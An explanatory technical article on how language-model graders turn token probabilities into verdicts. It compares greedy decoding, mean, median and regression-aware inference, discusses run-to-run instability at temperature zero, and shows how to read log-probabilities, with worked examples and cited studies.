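# Turning a language-model grader's probabilities into a single verdict

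## How a language-model grader produces a verdict

A grader is a language model that scores, classifies or compares pieces of text, usually written by another language model. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and the model an "LLM judge". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice's appeal to the weaknesses of expert raters and automatic metrics. Expert raters are thorough but slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are cheap but do badly on stories or instructions. A grader costs little per item and can still apply written criteria.

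A language-model grader assigns a probability to every verdict it could give, whether the verdict is a score, a label such as pass or fail, or a preferred answer. Most pipelines keep one verdict and discard the probabilities. A pipeline can get that verdict by taking the most probable one, averaging the possible scores, comparing a probability with a threshold, or forcing the output into a fixed format. These methods can produce different verdicts for the same answer, and they discard different information.

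### What the verdicts are for

Leaderboards are the most visible use of language-model graders. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses GPT-4o Mini as the grader for several metrics. Its developers reran each of these ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These widths are small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The developers advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

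Graders also act as filters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study graders that decide which of another system's outputs to suppress, for instance because they are toxic. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes graders that screen machine-written examples before a model trains on them.

The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce more of the answers that score well. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash model scored answers against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the score was the reward. At the best checkpoint, the number of validation answers with a perfect score had risen from 21 to 30 out of 81. *Rubricon* (2026) used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to score answers during training and to grade the held-out test, so a quirk of that grader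 could in principle affect both the training and the measured gain.

The effect of discarding the probabilities depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages many verdicts, so some of the noise cancels. A filter acts on each item separately, without this averaging. Training uses differences between scores, so two answers with the same score provide no signal about which is better.

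### One answer, two answers, several answers

In pointwise grading, the model reads one answer and returns either a score or a yes/no verdict. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers and either picks the better one or scores both in a single reply. Some prompts allow a tie. In listwise grading, it reads several answers and ranks them.

Grading seven answers pointwise takes seven calls. Comparing every pair takes 21, or 42 if each pair is graded in both orders. Using both orders is the usual remedy for position bias, a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A listwise prompt needs only one call, but position bias is worse and there are far too many possible orders to try them all.

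Which format works best seems to depend on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested graders on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it chose between the two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored the answers separately (79.3%) than when it chose between them (74.2%).

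One grading format can't simply replace another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B both to score answers and to compare them, and the two kinds of verdict conflicted in 23.32% of pairs. That figure includes pairs in which both answers got the same score but one won the comparison, and coarse scores produce many such ties.

### From the prompt to the verdict

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Suppose a prompt contains a question, an answer to it, and an instruction to rate the answer with an integer from 1 to 5. The software splits this prompt into tokens and feeds them to the model. The model then outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes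 nothing.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive number, the temperature, then the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. At $T=1$, if the logit of "4" exceeds the logit of "3" by 0.51, then "4" is about 1.67 times as probable as "3". The exponential never reaches zero, so a probability of 0 in a table is a rounded one.

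Software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the exponential, which stretches or shrinks the differences between them. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out, but neither changes their order. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention software picks the token with the highest logit instead.

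The last step is decoding, in which the software picks one token. It can draw a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or take the most probable one (greedy decoding). The pipeline reads the chosen token as the verdict. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model repeats the cycle for each token of that reasoning, and the probabilities at the verdict then also depend on the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided this with their locally run models by starting the reply themselves, with a prefix such as "Rating A:", so that the next token was the score.

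Programming interfaces usually report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to a log-probability of about −0.51, and 0.05 to about −3.00. Exponentiating the log-probability gives the probability back.

The verdict distribution is the set of probabilities that the grader gives to the allowed verdicts for one item. For a five-point scale it consists of five numbers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies graders that also take images, collects the log-probabilities of the rating tokens at the position of the score for this purpose. One verdict can correspond to several tokens, for example "Yes" and "yes", and then their probabilities have to be added. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for a yes-or-no grader:

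$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Here $Y$ is the total probability, at the verdict position, of the tokens that count as yes, and $N$ is the same total for the tokens that count as no. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1, even if the model gave some probability to other tokens.

### Three answers on a five-point scale

Suppose a grader scores three answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 1 and puts all its probability on those five scores. The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them.

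| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.95 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.40 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 5 | 3.40 | 1.96 |

The mode is the most probable score. The mean is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean.

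The mode ranks C first and ties A and B, while the mean ranks A first and ties B and C. The standard deviation is different for all three answers, but it alone doesn't show which answer is good.

*TrustJudge* proves the first half of this in general: two verdict distributions with different amounts of uncertainty can receive the same discrete score. The theorem also shows that the two distributions constructed in the proof have different means, but not every pair does, as B and C show.

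The tie between B and C also depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of a 4 for answer B then rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and its mean from 3.40 to 3.68, while the mean of C rises to 3.77. The modes don't change. Means should therefore be compared only at the same temperature.

The spreads in the table are wide for a real grader. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers without reasoning first, Wang, Zhang and Choi found an average standard deviation of 0.103 with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Answer C is an extreme case, included because its average score, 3.40, is close to scores that the grader would almost never give.

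### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

**The spread of the verdict distribution** is calculated for one item from one pass through the model, without human labels. Standard deviation and entropy both measure this spread. Entropy is highest when all verdicts are equally probable.

**Change between identical runs** occurs when a grader gives different scores to the same prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three graders three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the task was to pick the better of two conversations or call a tie, the most consistent grader, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in 61.3% of cases. Scores were much more consistent in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, where between 86% and 90% of items got the same score in all five runs at temperature 0.7. Checking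 facts probably leaves a grader less room for judgment than choosing between two conversations.

The spread of the verdict distribution is related to, but different from, how much the verdict changes between runs. If the grader answers with a single token sampled at temperature 1, the chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.43 for answer A, 0.36 for B and 0.52 for C. Answer C has by far the widest spread but the most repeatable verdict, because it has only two possible scores. Greedy decoding removes nearly all of the change between runs but doesn't change the spread of the distribution.

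Measuring **the chance that the verdict is wrong** requires an outside standard. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) counts a verdict as correct if it matches the ground truth, and measures the error rate among verdicts the grader does not withhold. A grader can give consistent verdicts and still have a high error rate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders score student essays several times. One or two runs were enough for a reproducible score, but on a scale from 0 to 1000, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. They cannot both be right, and averaging more runs would only estimate each grader's bias more precisely. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings.

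Asking the grader how confident it is also doesn't reliably show how likely it is to be wrong. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model predict the rolls of 500 loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 14.8 when its predictions were almost perfect. Estimating the chance of error from a grader's numbers requires calibrating them on items with known answers.

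**Disagreement among human raters** comes from both the item and the people rating it. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources: raters interpret the task differently, they have lapses of attention, and they must choose one option even when they find several reasonable (forced choice). A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or as harmless must still tick one box, so the record shows a firm opinion the rater did not hold.

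More labels reduce ignorance about where the raters stand, but they don't remove real disagreement, and Lail's paper builds on this difference. If 40% of raters would give answer C a 1 and 60% would give it a 5, then the distribution for C predicts the raters perfectly. If every rater would give it a 5, the same distribution means the grader is very uncertain about something people find obvious. The five probabilities are identical in both cases, so we need human ratings to tell them apart.

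### Hiding and preserving uncertainty

A method preserves uncertainty if a later user can recover it from what the pipeline stored, and hides it otherwise. A pipeline that computes the whole verdict distribution but logs only "4" hides the uncertainty as completely as one that never used the probabilities.

A later user cannot tell answer B from A if only the mode (4) is stored, or from C if only the mean (3.40) is stored. Storing the mean and standard deviation together preserves the spread but generally not the shape, since many different distributions share B's mean and standard deviation. C is an exception because its standard deviation of 1.96 is the largest possible for a mean of 3.40 on this scale, and only one distribution reaches it. The loss is greater still with a yes-or-no grader, and *Auditing the Judge* describes the sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability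 behind it.

Storing all five probabilities preserves the full spread. It also lets a later user work out how often repeated runs would agree, provided the verdict is a single token and the temperature is on record. The stored probabilities don't give the chance of error or the disagreement among raters, because the grader's output contained neither, but anyone who later collects human ratings can compare them with the stored distributions. Storing score distributions also let Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, try several ways of combining those of six small graders without running any grader again.

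## Greedy decoding and the most likely verdict

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so for a single-token verdict it usually returns the mode of the verdict distribution. For answer B in the example above, it should return a 4 every time. Sampling at temperature 1 returns a 4 in 50% of runs, a 3 in 30%, and another score in the remaining 20%.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that the verdict is the most likely one or that the next run will give the same verdict, though pipelines that use this setting usually assume both. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies both assumptions, describing the output at temperature zero as something that "is, or should be, deterministic".

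### When greedy decoding misses the mode

A verdict such as "3.5" takes several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, write it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t_j$ is the $j$th token of the verdict $y$, and $t_{<j}$ are the tokens before it. Greedy decoding maximises each factor in turn, which doesn't always maximise the product.

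Suppose a grader gives scores with one decimal place (the numbers are again invented). The first digit is 4 with probability 0.60 and 3 with probability 0.40. After "4.", the next digit is 0 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. After "3.", it is 5 with probability 0.90 and 0 with probability 0.10. The most likely verdict is 3.5, with probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks 4 and then 0, the more likely digit at each step, and returns 4.0, which has probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33.

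Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished outputs and comparing their total probabilities. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to approximate the mode: greedy decoding, beam search, and drawing several samples and keeping the most probable one.

Greedy decoding can return the less likely verdict even when each verdict is a single token, because a verdict can have more than one spelling. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.45, greedy decoding returns "No", although the two spellings of yes add up to 0.55. Lukasik and colleagues give a similar example with free-text answers. A model asked to name the hottest month gives probability 0.28 to "May", 0.25 to "July", 0.24 to "Month of July" and 0.23 to "July 2023". "May" is the most probable string, although the answers that name July add up to 0.72.

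If a grader writes out its reasoning before its verdict, greedy decoding gives the most likely verdict after one particular reasoning trace, and a different trace might have led to a different verdict.

### Choosing the verdict with the highest expected utility

The mode isn't always the best verdict to report, even when greedy decoding finds it. Decision theory gives a general rule. Let $y$ be the correct verdict, for example the score a human annotator would give, and let $v$ be the verdict the pipeline reports. A utility function $m(y, v)$ states how good it is to report $v$ when the correct verdict is $y$. The pipeline doesn't know $y$, but it can weight each possibility by its probability $p(y)$ and choose the verdict with the highest expected utility:

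$$v^* = \arg\max_{v} \sum_y p(y)\, m(y, v)$$

Machine translation researchers call this rule minimum Bayes risk decoding. For translations, finding the maximum usually takes a heuristic search over candidate texts. Lukasik and colleagues point out that for scores, simple formulas give the answer, and which formula applies depends on how the evaluation counts errors.

Exact-match utility is 1 if $v = y$ and 0 otherwise. Only the term where $y = v$ remains in the sum, so the expected utility of reporting $v$ is $p(v)$. The best choice is the mode, the verdict with the highest probability.

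Under **absolute error**, the utility is $-|y - v|$, so being off by two points is twice as bad as being off by one. Raising the reported score slightly increases the error by that amount if the correct score is at or below the reported one, and reduces it by the same amount if the correct score is above it. Raising the score therefore reduces the expected error when more than half of the probability lies above it. Likewise, lowering the score helps when more than half lies below it. Neither change helps at the median, so the median is the best choice.

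**Squared error.** The utility is $-(y - v)^2$, which punishes large errors much more than small ones. If $\mu$ is the mean of the distribution, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - v)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\mu - v)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $v$, and the other part is zero when $v = \mu$, so the best choice is the mean, or the whole number nearest to it if the pipeline must report a whole score.

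Lukasik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a product review that reads "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". The task is to predict its star rating. In their example the model gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2. These are the expected results of reporting each one:

| Reported rating | Chance of exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
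|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.40 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

Each rating is best by one measure. The mean can never match a whole-number label exactly, and the mode has more than twice the squared error of the other two. The median isn't always a compromise, though. For answer C, which has a probability of 0.4 on a score of 1 and 0.6 on a score of 5, the median and mode are both 5.

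The same rule explains the July example. Evaluations of short answers often use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. "July" earns full credit if the correct answer is "July", two thirds if it is "July 2023" and one half if it is "Month of July". Its expected F1 score is about 0.52, compared with 0.28 for "May".

All of this assumes that $p(y)$ is the probability that verdict $y is correct. A pipeline doesn't have that probability, so it uses the grader's own distribution instead. Lukasik and colleagues defend this by arguing that the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. That is a reason to expect reasonable probabilities from a well-trained model, but it doesn't guarantee them for a particular grader and rubric. If the probabilities are wrong, the verdict with the highest expected utility may be wrong too.

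### Regression-aware inference

Lukasik and colleagues used this argument to develop regression-aware inference, or RAIL. The method samples several answers from the model, 16 in most of their experiments, and reports their mean or median, depending on the error metric. The basic version needs only the sampled answers. A refinement weights each answer by a power of its probability, which imitates sampling at a lower temperature.

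They tested it in 2024 on rating how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5, and on predicting the star rating of an Amazon review, with 1,500 examples for each task. The models were three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model family now several generations old. The table shows the error of greedy decoding and of RAIL at an effective temperature of 0.25, measured as root mean squared error for sentence similarity and mean absolute error for reviews.

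| Task | Model size | Greedy | RAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.050 |
| Sentence similarity | Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.036 |
| Sentence similarity | Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.018 |
| Amazon reviews | Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 | 0.021 |
| Amazon reviews | Middle | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.016 |
| Amazon reviews | Largest | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.003 |

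RAIL had the lower error in all six comparisons, but the gains were modest and shrank as the models grew. Lukasik and colleagues connect this to the entropy of the sampled answers, which on the Amazon reviews fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.36 for the largest. When nearly all the probability is on one score, the mode, median and mean are almost the same, so the choice between them barely changes the verdict.

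The pattern is less clear for sentence similarity, where entropy fell only from 1.14 to 0.98. With samples drawn at temperature 1 and no reweighting, the mean reduced the largest model's error from 0.628 to 0.580, a larger relative reduction than the smallest model's, from 1.078 to 1.007. So the gain depends on the temperature and how much the model's answers still vary, as well as on the model's size.

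Keeping the most probable of the 16 samples gave a higher error than greedy decoding in all six comparisons.

Su and Lease retested RAIL in 2026 with four newer models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their six datasets covered sentence similarity, translation quality and the quality of generated code. RAIL's scores correlated slightly better with the human scores than those from ordinary prompting (0.560 against 0.550), but their error was slightly higher (25.5% of the score range against 25.1%). Su and Lease suggest that RAIL improved the ranking of the items without correcting the scale, since averaging cannot fix a model that scores everything too high.

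There is probably more to it, because for ordinary prompting Su and Lease sampled one answer at temperature 0.7 instead of decoding greedily. The mean of a distribution cannot have a higher expected squared error than a random draw from it, however badly calibrated the distribution is, so the two methods must have used different distributions. RAIL ran at an effective temperature of 0.25 and could produce only fixed-length numbers made of digits and a decimal point. Either difference could have shifted the scores. The result shows that the implementation can cancel the gain from a better decision rule, but not how RAIL compares with greedy decoding on these models.

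### Where greedy decoding is the right choice

Greedy decoding needs one reply per item, where RAIL used 16, and it works with any API that returns text, even if the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

Greedy decoding also returns scores that the rubric defines. If a rubric describes what a 3 and a 4 look like, a reader can check a verdict of 4 against the description, but there is no description for a 3.4. The drawback is that many answers end up with the same score.

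Greedy decoding is the best choice for a one-token verdict with a single spelling when only exact agreement counts and the probabilities are sound. Only exact agreement counts when developers validate a grader by the percentage of items on which it matches a human label. Sampling one verdict gives lower agreement. If human labels followed the distribution for answer B, a greedy verdict would match the label 50% of the time and a sampled verdict 36%.

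For yes-or-no verdicts, it mostly doesn't matter whether you use the mode, median or mean, because the more probable label is also the median and the rounded mean. Greedy decoding is therefore sound for a pass/fail check as long as false passes and false fails are equally bad.

Another advantage of the mode is that it depends only on which verdict is most probable, not on the size of its lead. An overconfident grader still has the right mode if it ranks the verdicts correctly. The mean is more sensitive to the exact probabilities, as the earlier example of halving the temperature showed.

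### Does temperature zero make verdicts repeatable?

Because sampling is random, a grader's verdict can change between runs. The standard remedy is to set the temperature to zero. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), for example, sets the temperature to zero for most of its tests "to achieve as much repeatability as possible".

Setting the temperature to 0 does make a grader's verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose repeatedly between the same pairs of answers on 29 tasks. An average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same task at temperature 1, compared with 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. These figures may overstate the inconsistency, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between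 runs. A grader that favours whichever answer comes first would appear to change its verdict even if its output were perfectly repeatable. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes changes more likely.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) removed the shuffling and ran a much larger test. Four graders compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model, always in the same order. The main grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari generated the answers once and stored them, set the temperature to zero, kept each grader's version fixed, and ran every comparison ten times. The prompts came from two public benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts).

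Ayyagari's flip rate is the chance that two runs of the same comparison disagree, and a change from a win to a tie counts as a disagreement. For the main grader, it was 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. With ten runs, the flip rate can be up to twice Yagubyan's measure. If nine runs agree and one differs, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, while Ayyagari's gives 20%, because 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree.

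Disagreement between runs was very unevenly distributed across comparisons. On Arena-Hard, 87.5% of the comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. For the other 12.5%, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. Only 26% of these comparisons had just one run that differed from the rest, and half split seven to three or closer.

The graders differed far more in how often their verdicts changed:

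| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

A smaller test on newer models also found large differences between graders. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three graders score 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times each at temperature zero. It measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The graders agreed less with each other than with their own repeated scores, with alpha between graders ranging from 0.76 to 0.82.

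**Effect on leaderboards.** Most of the changes cancelled out when Ayyagari averaged them over hundreds of prompts. With the main grader, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. No model went from beating the reference model to losing to it under any of the four graders. The middle of the ranking was less stable. On AlpacaEval 2, the main grader placed Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B in six runs and below it in four.

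Other graders gave less stable rankings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed about one verdict in 800, gave a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

Even perfectly repeatable verdicts would not make the order of neighbouring models reliable. Ayyagari estimated how often these models would swap places if the benchmark had drawn different prompts. For the main grader on Arena-Hard, variation from the choice of prompts alone made six of the nine neighbouring pairs statistically indistinguishable, and adding the variation between runs did not change that number.

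**Possible causes.** Ayyagari measured the changes but did not isolate their cause, and takes three candidates from earlier work. First, a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Second, some large models send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, and other users' requests in the same batch can influence which ones. Third, the provider may run identical requests on different hardware. Each of these can change the logits slightly, which is enough for greedy decoding to pick a different token if two are almost tied.

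The effect also occurs outside commercial services. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran two open models themselves, five times per prompt at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The researchers call rounding differences the likely cause but did not confirm it. The models wrote full-length answers, not verdicts. A long text has many places where the top two tokens can be nearly tied, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

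This matters for Ayyagari's results because the graders wrote an explanation before each verdict. A grader that writes only the verdict can encounter a near-tie only once, so its verdicts should be more repeatable, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

**Limits of the study.** All four graders ran on one platform, Google Cloud, so the flip rates may differ elsewhere. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from reusing stored replies, which would make verdicts look more repeatable than they are. If the platform did this more for some models than others, it could explain part of the difference between graders. The main grader ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, and a larger budget could make its verdicts more or less stable.

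### What a single greedy run conceals

A single greedy run produces one verdict per item, so a comparison that would come out the same way ten times out of ten looks the same as one that would split six to four. In Ayyagari's study, the verdict changed at least once in about one comparison in eight with the main grader, and no single run could show which ones. The problem is easy to overlook because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, and a developer who believes the output is deterministic has no reason to run the grader again.

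A few repetitions are enough to estimate how often a grader's verdicts change across a whole benchmark, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. But they give little information about any single item. If a model loses a comparison in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning that comparison still extends from 0 to about 45%.

Repeating a greedy run also doesn't recover the verdict distribution. For answer C, the logits of 5 and 1 differ by about 0.41, far more than a rounding difference, so ten greedy runs that ask only for the score would almost certainly all return 5. The verdict would look settled, but ten samples at temperature 1 would contain about four 1s. The grader's 40% probability on the lowest score shows up only if the pipeline samples repeatedly or reads the probabilities directly.

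## Reading the probability of each verdict

Many programming interfaces can return the log-probability of each token in a reply, together with those of its closest competitors. A pipeline can use these to recover the verdict distribution from a single call:

1. Find the position in the reply where the verdict appears.
2. Collect the log-probabilities of the allowed verdict tokens at that position.
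3. Exponentiate them to get probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same verdict, such as "3", " 3" with a leading space, and "three".
5. Add up the probabilities of all the allowed verdicts and record the total, called the valid mass.
6. Divide each verdict's probability by the valid mass so that the results sum to 1.

The probability behind a verdict can distinguish correct from incorrect solutions much better than the verdict alone. In *Auditing the Judge*, three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judged whether their own solutions to maths problems were correct. Their judgements were measured by AUROC, the chance that a correct solution gets a higher value than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems, AUROC was 0.582 with the yes-or-no verdict and 0.873 with the probability.

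### A worked example

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini score journal articles from one to four stars, the scale used in the UK's national assessment of university research. They requested the five most probable tokens at every position. One reply was "Score: 3" followed by an asterisk and two line breaks. It consisted of five tokens: "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and the asterisk with its line breaks. The verdict is therefore the fourth token, and the interface returned this list for it:

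| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | −0.00323 | 0.99678 | 3 |
| "2" | −5.75323 | 0.00317 | 2 |
| "4" | −9.87823 | 0.00005 | 4 |
| space | −17.37823 | 0.00000003 | no verdict |
| " three" | −19.62823 | 0.000000003 | 3 |

The probabilities of the valid scores sum to about 0.99999995 (the sum printed in the paper is missing a 9), so rescaling them changes almost nothing. Thelwall and Yang ignored numbers written as words, which makes no difference here either. They gave the missing score, 1, a probability of zero. This is safe here because a token missing from the list can't be more probable than the last one on it, at about three in a billion.

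Reading the first position instead would have failed without warning. The tokens listed there are "Score" (0.774), a marker for bold text (0.222), "I" (0.002), "Based" (0.0008) and "3" (0.0006). Only "3" is an allowed verdict, so rescaling turns its 0.0006 into 100%. If the remaining probability of 0.00023 all belonged to other allowed verdicts, the share of "3" would be only 73%.

The log-probabilities are also less precise than their many decimal places imply. Throughout this reply, the gap between any two log-probabilities at the same position is a multiple of 0.125, so the software probably rounds the logits to steps of that size. When two verdicts are about equally likely, one step changes the probability by three percentage points.

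The probabilities can also change between identical calls. Thelwall and Yang sent one query five times, and four of the replies had the same text. The probability of a 3 was 82% in two of those four and 92% in the other two. Thelwall and Yang do not explain this difference, which corresponds to a shift of about 1 in the gap between the two logits, or eight of the steps above. Answer C's two scores are only 0.41 apart, so a shift that large could reverse its verdict even under greedy decoding.

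### Finding the verdict in the reply

Thelwall and Yang made the score easier to find by asking for nothing else and limiting each reply to five tokens. A few replies still began with words such as "Based on the provided abstract" and were cut off before reaching a score.

Finding the verdict is harder when the grader explains itself first, because the explanation can contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* looks for the text "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If that text is missing, it looks for a digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating". A manual check of 300 replies found no errors. *ReGround* (2026), which uses a grader to match reviewers' comments with passages of a paper, checks whether the last visible character of the reply is A or B, and then looks for the last token that is one of these letters. If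 there is none, it calls the grader again, and after a fixed number of attempts it marks the item as failed.

A pipeline can avoid searching for the verdict by making it the next token. In *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), LinkedIn's labelling system ends the prompt just before the answer and reads the logits for yes and no without generating any text. Wang, Zhang and Choi achieved the same effect by prefilling the reply with words such as "Rating A:".

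### Spelling variants and scores made of several tokens

Adding up spelling variants requires a rule for which tokens count. Counting every token that starts with "no", ignoring capitals and spaces, is too broad. *Auditing the Judge* found 765 matches in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". Switching to exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011 in that study, presumably because a grader about to answer yes or no gives almost no probability to "November". Exact matching is still safer, provided the list includes the variants with spaces and capitals.

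When a verdict is split over several tokens, its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities, as with the score of 3.5 earlier. The Llama models in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) choose between the labels SUPPORTS, which their tokenizer splits into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES, which it splits into "REF" and "UTES". In rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to the less probable label.

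Reading only the first token can also give the wrong probability for a numeric score. Suppose a grader uses a scale from 1 to 10 and its tokenizer splits 10 into "1" and "0". If the first token is "1" with probability 0.30, and "0" follows it 90% of the time, then a score of 10 has probability 0.27 and a score of 1 has probability 0.03. A pipeline that reads only the first token would assign the full 0.30 to a score of 1.

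When a grader scores from 0 to 100, an interface that gives token probabilities only for the positions in the generated reply can't supply the whole distribution. If the software splits a reply of 87 into "8" and "7", the interface lists the alternatives to "7" after an "8", but not what would have followed a "9". If 87 is a single token, a list of 20 tokens can't include all 101 scores. Someone running an open model can calculate the probability of every score separately. With a commercial interface, it is easier to choose verdicts that are single tokens, such as the digits 1 to 5 or the letters A to E.

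### Verdicts missing from the list

Commercial interfaces usually return only the most probable tokens, often 20. A verdict missing from a list of 20 has a probability below 5%, because each listed token is at least as probable and the 21 probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. With a list of five, the limit is about 17%. The limit is usually much lower in practice, because the missing verdict can't be more probable than the last token on the list, and its probability can't be more than what remains after adding up the listed ones.

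Researchers fill in missing probabilities in different ways. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* gives a missing score a probability of 0.00001. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models answer survey questions, divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, up to a cap. If the list contains no valid option, it gives every option the same probability. A formatting failure then looks like an even split between the options, so the pipeline should flag such items separately.

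*MoVa* (2025), which classifies the moral values expressed in texts, gives the chosen label a probability of 1 if the other label is not among the model's 20 most probable tokens. This is a reasonable approximation when the chosen label had a probability of 0.99, but not when it had 0.30 and most of the probability went to tokens that are not labels.

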